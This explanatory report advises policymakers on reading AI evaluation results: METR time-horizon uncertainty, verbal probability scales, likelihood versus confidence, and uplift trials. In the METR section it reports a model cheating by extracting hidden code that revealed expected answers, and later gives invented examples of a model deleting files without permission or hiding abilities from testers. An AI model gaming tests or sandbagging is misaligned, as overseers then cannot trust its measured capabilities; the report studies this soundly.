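The second estimate for Opus 4.5 is more precise because METR (2026) had increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, which is small compared with these intervals.

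The gain in precision didn't last, because models soon began to solve the hardest tasks in the larger set too. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, pointed out that the interval for Opus 4.6, 5 to 66 hours, was too wide to tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy". When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to the chart in May, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

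A confidence interval doesn't capture uncertainty about how to count runs in which the model cheated. METR (2026) caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR's standard practice is to mark such runs as failures, which gives an estimate of 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. Discarding them leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the upper end of the resulting interval is 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

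METR considered none of the three values a robust measurement. An official who quoted 11.3 hours because it came from the standard method would give the right number but omit that METR did not consider it robust. METR instead relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and the long-term trend to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly ahead of the best existing models and would not enable fully automated AI research.

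METR published its latest update on 20 November 2026. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon doubles every 3.6 months. Faisal took these figures from The Information's coverage, so a briefing that uses them should take the exact values and intervals from METR.

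### Hours of human work, not hours of independence

METR's January 2026 note responds to readers who kept overstating the precision of the results and drawing conclusions that the results didn't support. The hours in a model's time horizon measure how long a task would take a person. The most natural mistake is to think that a model with a five-hour horizon can work alone for five hours. Models are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete, so one might finish a five-hour task in an hour. It might also run for ten hours on a hard problem and fail. A rule that required human checks "before the model reaches its time horizon" would therefore make no sense.

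People also treat the horizon as a precise value. One author saw little sense in caring whether a new model was 10% or 20% above the previous best. Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable than their separate confidence intervals suggest, because models tend to succeed and fail at the same tasks. Even so, a minister can learn almost nothing from a headline about a narrow new record.

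Many readers apply a model's software horizon to all kinds of work. METR found similar horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model operates a computer by looking at the screen. A model with a software horizon of five hours would have a horizon of three to seven and a half minutes on such tasks. A labour ministry that used the software figure to predict the future of clerical jobs could be badly wrong. Marcus observed in *The latest AI scaling graph* that the original paper made no claim about tasks in general and that social media posts had added that claim.

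The last mistake is to assume that a model can take over all tasks shorter than its horizon. Some tasks are worth automating only if the model succeeds more than 98% of the time, because failures are costly or hard to detect. Doubling the horizon also doesn't halve the remaining human work. Even if people step in half as often, the model's failures will probably be more complicated and take longer to fix.

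The human times are also hard to apply when planning to replace staff, because METR's professionals come to each task without knowing the project, much like a new hire or a freelance contractor. An employee who knows the system might finish a "two-hour" task in far less time, so a model with a two-hour horizon can't necessarily do two hours of that employee's work.

### What the trend can support

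METR's author put much more weight on the slope of the trend than on any single model's score. An error large enough to make one score nearly useless changes the estimated speed of progress only moderately. In Lee's article, GPT-4, released in March 2023, has a horizon of about 4 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has one of about 12 hours. That is 7.5 doublings in 35 months, or one every 4.7 months. The doubling time would be 5.6 months if the true value for Opus 4.6 were 5 hours, and 3.5 months if it were 66 hours.

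The choice of starting year matters more. In its January update, METR estimated a doubling time of 196 days for the period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Over a year, these rates would multiply the horizon by about 3.6, 7 and 17. An adviser could honestly report any of the three, but a minister who heard only the 89-day figure would prepare for much more capable systems in 2027 than one who heard only the 196-day figure. The choice of tasks also affects the result. With the old task set, the doubling time since 2024 had been 109 days.

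Press accounts sometimes confuse these numbers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) and Faisal both reported that the original chart showed a doubling every four months. Kwa and colleagues had estimated about seven months and noted that the trend might have accelerated since 2024. A reader who compared the supposed four months with the newest estimate of 3.6 months would conclude that progress had barely sped up since the original chart.

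Extrapolating a trend requires more care than reading the trend itself. Kwa and colleagues predicted that within five years AI would be able to automate many software tasks that take people a month, if the results carried over to real-world software work. Readers can accept every measurement in the paper and still doubt that the results carry over.

### The case against the measure

Some critics think the measurements are too weak to use. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the chart's human completion times come from a tiny, unrepresentative group. METR recruited mainly through its employees' professional contacts and used 286 successful attempts for 97 of its tasks, or about three per task. It also paid participants by the hour, so most could earn more by working slowly, despite bonuses for speed.

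Witkin's strongest evidence comes from METR, which found that its own engineers were 5 to 18 times faster than its contractors on problems in METR's code. If experts need one hour for a task that METR lists as taking five, a "five-hour" horizon overstates how much expert work the model can replace. The published confidence intervals don't account for this error, because METR holds the human times constant when it resamples the tasks.

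He also objects that the tasks are too tidy. None of the models in the original paper succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half, which METR itself considered closer to real work. Some tasks have public solutions that models may have seen in training. *How to game the METR plot*, a blog post, adds that the original set had only six tasks of two to four hours, most of them from cybersecurity contests. A developer could raise its model's time horizon by training it for such contests, without making it much better at anything else.

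METR did not comment on Witkin's article before publication, but it had already addressed several of these points. It acknowledges that its human times are probably too long and that its tasks are cleaner than real work. Its main defence is that the trend would hold anyway. If every human time were five times too long, correcting the error would cut each horizon to a fifth but leave the doubling time unchanged. METR's author added that the tasks differ in length by a factor of about 10,000, so even errors that grow with task length wouldn't affect the doubling time much.

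Witkin replies that experts may save much more time on long tasks than on short ones, which would make the real growth slower. Suppose, as an invented example, that experts are no faster than METR's contractors at one-minute tasks but ten times faster at 16-hour tasks, and that the gap widens steadily in between. Measured in expert time, a rise from one minute to 16 hours would then be a rise from one minute to 96 minutes, or 6.6 doublings instead of 9.9. A doubling time of seven months would become about ten and a half. That is a bigger change than METR's "much" suggests, but the growth would still be exponential and fast.

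METR's evidence for the recent acceleration is weaker. In January it had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. Its author conceded that if METR had systematically misjudged the long tasks, it could also have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025. Timing errors alone can't easily explain a rise from minutes to many hours, so Witkin goes too far in concluding that the chart is worthless. But his criticisms are a good reason to distrust exact horizons and small changes in the doubling time.

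In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares METR's chart with records of how AI performs inside companies. He found that the length of real research tasks that models completed at OpenAI with 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations from the chart had predicted. This makes the condition that Kwa and colleagues attached to their forecast look doubtful, but it doesn't show that METR mismeasured performance on its own tasks. Staff may also hand messier work to better models, which would hold down OpenAI's figures.

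METR's November update partly answers the complaint about tidy tasks. According to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review report, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A policymaker who saw only the working-week time horizon would miss these results, which matter a good deal for claims that AI can take over research.

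### How officials respond to confidence intervals

Publishing a margin of error helps only if readers take it into account. The most direct evidence on whether policymakers do so comes from development economics. *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) surveyed 400 people through the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank, mostly at workshops and at the banks' headquarters. About a fifth were policymakers (programme officers, evaluation specialists and mid-level ministry staff from government agencies). Two fifths were practitioners, such as the banks' operational staff, and the rest were researchers.

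Respondents considered hypothetical programmes, such as cash payments to families, that might raise school enrolment from its current level of 90%. They first assigned probabilities to the possible effects. The experimenters then showed them results from two studies, one of which was two percentage points better or worse than they had expected. The results came with narrow confidence intervals, wide ones or none, chosen at random. Respondents then gave their probabilities again, and Vivalt and Coville compared the change with what the rules of probability required, given each person's starting beliefs.

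The study measured the change on a scale where 0 means that a person ignored the new results and 1 means they adopted them completely. Good news moved people 0.17 further than bad news. When the analysis included only answers between 0 and 1, the difference fell to 0.08, which could be due to chance. Respondents also didn't discount imprecise results enough. When intervals were wide rather than narrow, they reduced the weight they gave the results by 0.12 less than they should have. The evidence for this effect is weaker because it was clear in only one of three analyses.

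Vivalt and Coville simulated the combined effect of the two biases on a typical respondent who reads six studies. This person would expect the programme to raise enrolment by 4.5 percentage points, when the evidence justified 4.1, and the range they considered 95% likely would be 31% too narrow. Policymakers knew less about the programmes than researchers did, but started out more optimistic and more certain. The experiment found no significant difference in how the groups responded to evidence, though it included too few policymakers to rule out a modest one.

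Respondents did give the intervals some weight. In another part of the survey, 308 of them divided real money between cash transfers, school meals and further research. Those who saw wide intervals gave 8.4 percentage points less of the money to cash transfers than those who saw narrow ones.

A follow-up with 877 online workers suggests that many people don't understand what an interval means. Participants could spend tokens on study results of varying precision. A rational buyer with their beliefs would have paid about 40 tokens for the most precise result and 5 for the least precise, but participants paid 22 and 17. When they saw equivalent sample sizes instead of intervals, they paid 26 and 15, which is better but still far from ideal. They also paid more for a 99% interval than for a 95% interval that carried the same information.

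### From school enrolment to AI scores

Officials probably respond weakly to intervals in AI evaluations too. In the experiment, officials, researchers and online workers all did so, and an official who reads "12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66" faces the same kind of problem as one who reads about a school programme. METR's intervals may be even harder to use. The experiment's intervals extended equally far above and below the estimate, but METR's interval for Opus 4.6 extends 54 hours above it and only 7 hours below.

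The stronger response to good news is much harder to apply to AI evaluations. Everyone in the experiment could agree that higher enrolment was good. A higher time horizon may be good news to a minister for industry and bad news to one responsible for security, so the same bias could push their estimates in opposite directions. Vivalt and Coville's results therefore don't show that policymakers in general overestimate or underestimate AI.

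The experiment also gave respondents the interval, and survey staff sat with them while they considered it. A legislator who reads about a time horizon in the news may never see the interval. The studies in the experiment were repeated measurements of the same programme, so each made the answer more certain. In AI, the next result is usually for a new model, and an official who has become confident about the old one may be slow to notice that the earlier evidence no longer applies.

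Given the finding about sample sizes, an adviser writing a briefing on METR's January estimates could easily add that the set contained 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and that METR had timed people on only five of them. Researchers would have to test whether this helps officials who read AI evaluations. It wouldn't have helped with GPT-5.6 Sol, where the uncertainty came mostly from how to count the cheating.

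## Reading words of likelihood and confidence

METR's confidence intervals give readers numbers, but evaluators may offer only a word such as "unlikely", "remote" or "low" when they judge whether someone will misuse a model or whether its safeguards will fail. The writer usually has a rough range of probabilities in mind, and the reader assumes a different one. Neither notices the difference, because both would agree with the sentence.

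### The Joint Chiefs' "fair chance"

In early 1961 the CIA was planning to land about 1,000 Cuban exiles in Cuba to start the overthrow of Fidel Castro. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the American armed services, assessed the plan for Robert McNamara, the defense secretary. Their assessment of 3 February, published in the State Department's official record as *Memorandum From the Joint Chiefs of Staff to Secretary of Defense McNamara*, concluded that the plan had "a fair chance of ultimate success" if carried out in time.

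Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the assessment, meant "fair chance" as a warning, much as a grade of C means "fair" work. *War and Chance* (Friedman, 2019), a book about uncertainty in foreign policy, recounts how officials interpreted the phrase. Gray told a historian 15 years later that the chiefs had put the odds at about three in ten. McNamara recalled understanding that the plan was unlikely to work. David Shoup, the commandant of the Marine Corps, thought it "should have accomplished the mission". Supporters of the invasion, which failed in April, quoted the phrase in their briefing papers, and President Kennedy came to believe that the chiefs had endorsed the plan.

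People recalled these events after a disaster, when they had reasons to remember having doubts. But the spread of readings is easy to reproduce. The forecasting company Good Judgment asks people at its workshops what probability "a fair chance" conveys. *Vague verbiage in forecasting* reports answers from 15% to 75%. The median was 60%, twice Gray's figure, so a typical participant would have expected the invasion to succeed.

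Giving a number would not have removed all the ambiguity. The chiefs also wrote that ultimate success depended on a sizeable popular uprising or substantial follow-on forces, and they gave no probability for either. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume X* makes the "fair chance" conditional on significant local support developing within two days, but the chiefs' own concluding sentence has no such condition. Suppose the 30% applied only after an uprising, an uprising had a 50% chance of happening, and the plan was certain to fail without one. The overall chance of success would then have been 15%.

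The chiefs were also assessing a landing near the town of Trinidad, which the administration later moved to the Bay of Pigs, so anyone who quoted their phrase in April was applying it to a different operation. AI evaluations have the same problem when a developer updates a model after the tests, because "unlikely" then describes a version no longer in use.

### The "remote" risk from BSE

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, is a fatal brain disease that vets first identified in British cattle in 1986. In February 1989, a working party under the zoologist Sir Richard Southwood advised the government that the risk to people appeared "remote", but that the implications would be extremely serious if this judgement was wrong.

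The scientists had little evidence and relied heavily on a comparison with scrapie, a similar disease of sheep that had never been known to infect people. According to the European Environment Agency, no test could reliably detect BSE in live cattle before they showed symptoms, and nobody knew whether there was a safe level of exposure. A senior agriculture official had told colleagues in early 1988 that the ministry did not know whether people could catch BSE.

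A public inquiry led by Lord Phillips, a senior judge, reported in October 2000 that the government had not lied, because it believed the risk to humans was remote (Hansard (2000), the official record of Parliament, reproduces the main findings). But ministers and officials had kept citing the Southwood report as if it had settled the question scientifically, when the working party had given a provisional opinion. The BSE Inquiry's *Findings and Conclusions* (2000) reports that when new research cast doubt on the comparison with scrapie, the government did not hide it. But the government never told the public that the perceived likelihood of human infection had changed, and it repeatedly assured people that beef was safe.

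Officials feared that the public would overreact. The inquiry, quoted in The Independent, said they "did not trust the public to adopt as sanguine an attitude" as their own. The Los Angeles Times' *Britain Minimized ‘Mad Cow’ Illness, Report Says* noted that the silence extended to the people who had to carry out the precautions. Some of the precautions were badly enforced. A slaughterhouse worker who has heard only that beef is safe has little reason to remove a cow's spinal cord carefully. In March 1996, the government announced that ten people had developed a fatal brain disease, a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, most probably from BSE.

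"Remote" may have been a reasonable estimate in 1989 even though people did catch the disease, since remote possibilities sometimes come true. The officials' mistake was to treat a tentative judgement as firm and to keep repeating it as the evidence changed. In a Commons debate, one speaker complained that the official line "did not recognise the possible validity of any other view" (Hansard, 2001).

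"Remote" also describes only the likelihood. If the chance of human infection had been 2% and an epidemic would have killed 10,000 people, the expected toll would have been 200 deaths, enough to justify expensive precautions. The government did take precautions, but its public statements did not explain why they were necessary.

### Four official scales

Several institutions have tried to prevent such confusion by assigning a range of probabilities to each word. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, has a scale for its reports. American intelligence analysts follow Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203). British analysts use the government's "probability yardstick", shown here in its 2019 version. *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reproduces a fourth scale,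 which NATO adopted in 2016.

| Word | IPCC | US intelligence (ICD 203) | UK government | NATO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest step | "Exceptionally unlikely": below 1% | "Almost no chance" or "remote": 1–5% | "Remote chance": 0–5% | No separate step |
| Very or highly unlikely | Below 10% | 5–20% | 10–20% | Below 10% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 20–45% | 25–35% | 10–40% |
| Middle step | "About as likely as not": 33–66% | "Roughly even chance": 45–55% | "Realistic possibility": 40–50% | "Even chance": 40–60% |
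| Likely | Above 66% | 55–80% | 55–75% | 60–90% |
| Very or highly likely | Above 90% | 80–95% | 80–90% | Above 90% |
| Highest step | "Virtually certain": above 99% | "Almost certain": 95–99% | "Almost certain": 95–100% | No separate step |

An American analyst can call an event with a 40% chance "unlikely", while a British analyst would call it a "realistic possibility", which sounds like a reason to prepare. The American analyst would call an event with a 15% chance "very unlikely", but IPCC reports use that term only for less probable events.

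The IPCC's ranges also overlap, so anything "very unlikely" is "unlikely" too. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, point out that a reader could easily think "likely" stops at 90%, where "very likely" begins, although the IPCC's range for "likely" extends to 100%. The British scale has gaps instead, so it has no term for a probability of 7%.

All four are too coarse for rare catastrophes. The IPCC's lowest step covers both a one-in-200 chance and a one-in-a-million chance, although the first is 5,000 times as large. For a harm that could kill thousands of people, this difference could decide whether a government acts.

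### Do readers use the scales?

The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues tested the IPCC's scale in a series of experiments. In the first, which Mandel and Irwin describe, participants read sentences from IPCC reports containing "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely". They gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability they thought the authors had in mind. One group was given no definitions of the words. Another could consult the IPCC's table of definitions at any time. The last group saw the numbers in the sentence itself, as in "very likely [90% chance or greater]". This group's answers came closest to the IPCC's definitions.

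Wintle and colleagues report another study by Budescu's team that used the same three formats. Participants' best estimates fell within the IPCC's range 21% of the time without a key, 19% with the key in a separate table and 30% with the numbers in the sentence. The separate key therefore made no useful difference. The average estimates for "unlikely" and "likely" were 44% and 54%, a gap of ten percentage points, while the IPCC's ranges for the two words are at least 33 points apart. In a further study, participants opened the link to the key only one time in eight.

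Participants' interpretations also varied with their politics and their beliefs about climate change. Officials' existing views on whether AI is dangerous may similarly affect how they read "unlikely" in an evaluation report, though these experiments did not test that.

Wintle and colleagues recruited 924 members of the public, about half of them Australian, for an experiment. Participants read eight statements from American intelligence reports, including one that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" continue to deteriorate. The experimenters randomly assigned each participant to one of four formats and compared the answers with ICD 203.

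| Format | Average overlap with the official range | Best estimates within the official range |
|---|---|---|
| No key | 32% | 59% |
| Link to a table | 39% | 64% |
| Numbers pop up under the cursor | 40% | 65% |
| Numbers in the sentence | 66% | 82% |

Wintle and colleagues calculated overlap by dividing the part that two ranges share by the total span they cover. If a reader thinks "very unlikely" means 1–15% and the official range is 5–20%, the two share 10 points out of 19, or 53%. Mandel and Irwin object that this measure penalises precise readers. Someone who reads NATO's "even chance" as 45–55% is entirely within the official range of 40–60% but scores only 50%. When they reanalysed the data with a measure that avoids this problem, agreement was higher in all formats, but numbers in the sentence still helped just as much.

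Fewer than half of the people who had a link to the table opened it. Those who opened it still reached an overlap of only 44%, because on average they checked it for just two of the eight statements.

Participants also disagreed more about "unlikely" than about "likely". The standard deviation of their best estimates (how widely the answers spread around the average) was about 21 points for "unlikely" and 13 for "likely". This matters for AI reports because reassuring conclusions often take the negative form, such as "the model is unlikely to help a novice build a weapon".

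Training people to use a scale doesn't guarantee that they will use its words in the same way. Weather forecasters who have learned to attach particular numbers to phrases still vary in how they use them when the context changes, according to Wintle and colleagues. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2017) found that intelligence analysts' own interpretations of such phrases did not match their organisations' scales.

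Ho and colleagues suggest building scales from the way people already use the words. Researchers ask many people what number each word suggests, then set the boundary between two words at the number that people give equally often for both. Such a scale should be easier to follow, but individual readers will still interpret the words differently.

Mandel and Irwin's main experiment gives reason to doubt that reports need the words at all. They gave 1,202 people an invented intelligence forecast about whether half of 1,000 civilians in a crisis would survive. Some participants read that this was "likely", some read "likely" with the range 60–90%, and some read only the range. Both formats with numbers worked better than the word alone, but the range with the word worked no better than the range by itself.

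These readers were all members of the public or analysts, not ministers or legislators. Officials have more practice with such reports, but they read them quickly and often in summary. They probably open a separate key to the terms no more often than volunteers whose only task is to interpret the words.

### Likelihood and confidence

In April 2011, President Obama asked his advisers how likely it was that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. The head of the CIA's bin Laden unit put the probability at 95% and the agency's deputy director at about 60%, while teams assigned to argue the sceptical case gave estimates as low as 30% or 40%. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2013) notes that the president found the discussion confusing and even misleading. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, later recalled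 much talk of "percentages of confidence", a phrase that mixes likelihood with confidence, which analysts try to keep separate.

Likelihood is how probable an event is, and analytic confidence is how good the evidence is for the estimate of that probability. If a coin has landed heads in half of 10,000 tosses, it has a 50% chance of landing heads on the next toss, and confidence in this estimate is high. If a coin has either two heads or two tails, and there is no hint which, the best estimate is again 50%, but confidence is low because a single look at the coin would change the estimate to 0% or 100%.

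The two can combine in any way, as these invented statements about an AI model show:

| | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| **High likelihood** | The model will very probably solve this task, because it did so in 960 of 1,000 runs. | Users will probably find a way around the new safeguard within a year, but this is one expert's guess from older models. |
| **Low likelihood** | The model rarely deletes files without permission in this test, because it did so in 3 of 10,000 runs. | The model is probably not hiding abilities from testers, but they had two days and no access to its internal workings. |

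A minister who reads only "low likelihood" would treat the two statements in the bottom row alike. More testing under the same conditions would probably change little about the first. The second is the same kind of statement as Southwood's "remote". Another month of testing could overturn it, so it might be worth waiting for the results before deciding.

Readers can also confuse likelihood with confidence. "We have high confidence that there is a 10% chance of a serious attack" describes an unlikely event, but someone skimming may remember only "high" and "attack". "We have low confidence that the safeguards will fail" is worse, because even a careful reader can't tell whether the writer thinks failure is unlikely or the evidence is poor.

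A 2007 directive told American intelligence analysts to state and explain their level of confidence, but it did not define the levels, and agencies used them inconsistently, according to the National Intelligence University.

Likelihood and confidence are also hard to tell apart in the AI Security Institute's warning to Andy Burnham that AI "could" outpace human oversight, though this remained "highly uncertain". "Could" doesn't indicate how likely that outcome is, and "highly uncertain" mainly describes how little anyone knows.

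Kanishka Narayan's remark that a breach of Britain's cyber defences was "likely, if not inevitable" is ambiguous in another way. It can mean "likely, and perhaps inevitable" or "likely, but not inevitable". The first reading covers 55% to 100% on the British government's scale.

### What "very low" and "low" mean in a risk rating

Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 an overall risk rating of "very low" and Claude Opus 5.5 a rating of "low". None of the four official scales includes either term, and neither can be fully expressed as a probability, because risk combines likelihood with severity. A "low" risk could be a small chance of a catastrophe or a large chance of a minor problem.

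If Anthropic asked the same question and used the words in the same way both times, a reader can conclude that it judged the newer model to be riskier, but not by how much. Suppose "very low" meant a chance of serious harm below 1% a year and "low" meant 1–5%. The rating would change from "very low" to "low" if the estimate rose from 0.9% to 1.1%, which would hardly matter to a minister, or from 0.01% to 4%, a 400-fold increase.

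It is just as hard to tell from the words why the rating changed. The model may be more capable, its safeguards may be weaker, or more people may be using it. The developer may also have lost confidence in its earlier evidence and chosen a more cautious word without changing its best estimate of the risk. In that case, the remedy might be better tests rather than stronger safeguards.

A government also can't tell from the word "low" whether the risk is acceptable. A company that expects large benefits from a model may accept a risk that people who don't benefit would reject. Readers can't compare Anthropic's "low" with another developer's "low" unless both companies define the word the same way.

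A legislator could therefore fairly say that Anthropic rated Opus 5.5 as riskier than Opus 5. It would be a misreading to say that the risk had doubled or that Anthropic had found Opus 5.5 safe. The legislator could usefully ask Anthropic what range of probabilities it had in mind, which harms and what period the rating covers, and what changed between the two models.

### Words or numbers

The experiments are good reason to put numbers in the sentence. Numbers also let readers check a forecaster's record. If an institute gives 20 events a 10% chance each, about two should happen, and if ten do, its estimates were too low. This check is much harder with a word like "unlikely", because the writer can decide afterwards what it meant. Mandel and Irwin cite several studies in which people preferred to give probabilities in words but to receive them in numbers.

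American intelligence officials have argued for decades about whether to express likelihood as a percentage. Marchio's *If the Weatherman Can* recounts that in the 1970s Samuel Wilson, the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, wondered why his analysts couldn't give percentages as weather forecasters did. By 2015 the agency was telling its analysts that it did not condone percentages for likelihood.

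The usual objection to numerical probabilities is that they make an estimate look more precise than the evidence justifies. The National Intelligence Council, which produces US intelligence agencies' joint estimates, said in 2007 that exact figures would "imply more rigor than we intend". The objection is strong in AI because nobody has a record of past cases from which to calculate the chance that a model will help cause a catastrophe, so a figure such as 2% may be little more than one person's hunch.

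Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested whether stating probabilities as numbers makes decision makers reckless. They gave national security officials, mostly American military officers, hypothetical proposals such as a hostage rescue. Some officials read that the hostages were "likely" to be at a certain location, and others read that there was a 65% chance they were there. If numbers created a false sense of rigour, the officials given the number should have been more willing to act and less interested in waiting for more information.

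The opposite happened in a sample of 199 officials. On a seven-point scale, average support for the rescue fell from 5.3 with words to 4.5 with numbers, while support for waiting rose from 3.1 to 4.1. In another sample, 208 officials considered three kinds of proposal, and their support for acting showed no significant overall difference between words and numbers. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that numbers don't encourage recklessness than that they make officials cautious. Caution also isn't always right, since a delayed rescue can fail.

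It is also unclear how well the result applies to AI catastrophes. The hostage scenarios involved probabilities of 50% to 80%, which people can picture. A reader may respond differently to 0.1%, perhaps by rounding it down to zero.

Friedman and colleagues found that officials who estimated probabilities themselves were more overconfident when they answered in percentages than in words, and that the effect was largest among the least accurate estimators. AI developers and testing institutes could also become more overconfident if they started publishing percentages.

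Training may help. In a study of 1,894 national security officials reported in Friedman's *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), two minutes of training significantly improved performance. People can also get used to numbers. Analysts in a Canadian intelligence unit at first resisted adding figures such as "1/10" to their judgements because the figures looked like scientific measurements. Wintle and colleagues report that the analysts came to accept the practice over an eight-year trial, and that their manager said it drew more attention to the judgements themselves.

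Vague words can also convey more certainty than the writer intended. *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, mentions climate scientists whose imprecise forecasts readers took as more confident than they were. The word "remote" had the same effect when it described the risk from BSE. A probability of "somewhere between 0.1% and 10%, mostly by analogy with sheep" would have been much harder to turn into a promise that beef was safe.

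Giving a range also deals with much of the objection about false precision. Mandel and Irwin's participants did well with ranges as broad as 60–90%, so writers don't have to choose between "likely" and "73%". If a developer thinks the chance of serious harm is between 0.01% and 1% a year, it can publish that range and state the evidence for it. A minister would then see that the upper figure is 100 times the lower one, which the words "very low" would not show.

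## Reading uplift studies and tests without a comparison group

A risk rating such as "very low" depends partly on how much a model helps people who intend harm. Evaluators call this uplift, which is how much better people do a task with the model than with the tools they would otherwise use. A model that gives correct instructions for making a poison provides almost no uplift if people could easily find the same instructions in a library. A model can also provide a lot of uplift using only public information, for example by saving a novice months of searching.

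A test in which everyone uses the model can't measure uplift, because uplift is a comparison. Readers often miss this when a report describes something alarming that a model produced. They can also make the opposite mistake, concluding that the model doesn't help because a proper comparison found "no significant difference."

### Two groups and a ratio

To measure uplift, evaluators divide people at random into two groups and give both the same task. One group has the model, and the other has only ordinary tools such as search engines. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose dividing the first group's performance by the second's:

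U = performance with the model / performance without it

If 15 of 100 people succeed with the model and 10 of 100 succeed without it, U is 1.5. A value of 1 means the model made no difference.

The ratio is easy to understand, but it doesn't show how many more people succeed. A rise from 1% to 5% is a fivefold uplift, while a rise from 40% to 80% is only twofold. Among 1,000 people who try, the first rise adds 40 successes and the second adds 400. Readers need both success rates to calculate this difference.

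The ratio also requires dividing by zero when nobody succeeds without the model. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the resulting infinite ratio as a warning that the model has made a new kind of harm possible for these people. In a small study, this warning could easily be false. If each person has a 5% chance of succeeding without the model, everyone in a group of ten will fail about 60% of the time, and a single success in the group with the model would then count as infinite uplift.

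They recommend a third condition in which the model works alone, to test whether the person contributes anything. In their review, uplift studies by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta often had too few participants or no control group. Red-teaming, in which testers try to get harmful answers out of a model, rarely includes a comparison with other tools and usually ends once they get one of those answers.

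### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. From June to August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They used harmless materials and had 39 sessions of four hours each. Most were undergraduates, and half studied biological subjects.

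The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They blocked AI tools for the internet-only group, including AI summaries in search results. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous answers, so the trial measured how useful the models were, not how well their safeguards worked. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

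Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues registered their main measure, the number of people who completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, which would mean that the models slightly reduced people's chances of success, but one more success in the model group would have made the rates almost equal.

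### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "no effect"

Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if chance alone would have less than a 5% probability of producing one at least as large. Hong and colleagues tested only for an improvement. If the models had no effect, a result at least this favourable to the model group would occur about 76% of the time, so the difference was far from significant.

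A study can get such a result because the model has no effect, or because the study is too small to detect the effect. Its statistical power is the chance that it would detect an effect of a given size. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and about 75 people per group would have given them 90% power to detect that difference. But the tasks were much harder than they expected. They calculated that, with so few successes, the trial had only 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, and 73% power to detect a tripling, which would raise it to about 17%.

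By a common standard (80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level), groups of this size could reliably detect only a rise from 6.6% to at least about 22%. The trial used a one-sided test, which lowers the 22% threshold somewhat. Even so, if the models had doubled the number of novices who succeeded, the trial would probably have found "no significant difference". Detecting a doubling reliably would take more than 300 people in each group, about four times as many as the trial had.

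The confidence interval is more informative than the word "significant". For the main measure, the ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.24 to 2.62, which means the models might have cut the success rate by about three quarters or multiplied it by 2.6. Officials in Vivalt and Coville's experiment paid too little attention to wide intervals, so a briefing should explain this one in words.

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence testing as a better way to support a claim of safety. Researchers choose in advance the smallest effect that would matter, such as a fivefold increase, then test whether the data rule it out. Hong and colleagues didn't set such a limit, but their whole interval lies below 5, so the trial is good evidence that these models didn't make these novices five times as likely to succeed. It offers less reassurance to a minister who worries about a doubling.

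### What the other results add

Few people completed the core tasks, so the other results matter more than usual. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks. In cell culture, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, and the model group finished about six days earlier.

The difference in cell culture success had a P value of 0.059, narrowly missing significance, which requires a value below 0.05. The P value is the probability of a result at least this favourable if the models had no effect. When Hong and colleagues counted only people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the success rates were 79.7% and 62.5% and the P value was 0.025. A reader could therefore report the effect as significant or not, depending on which analysis they cite. The analysis that includes more participants is safer, because people who drop out of one group may differ from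 those who drop out of the other.

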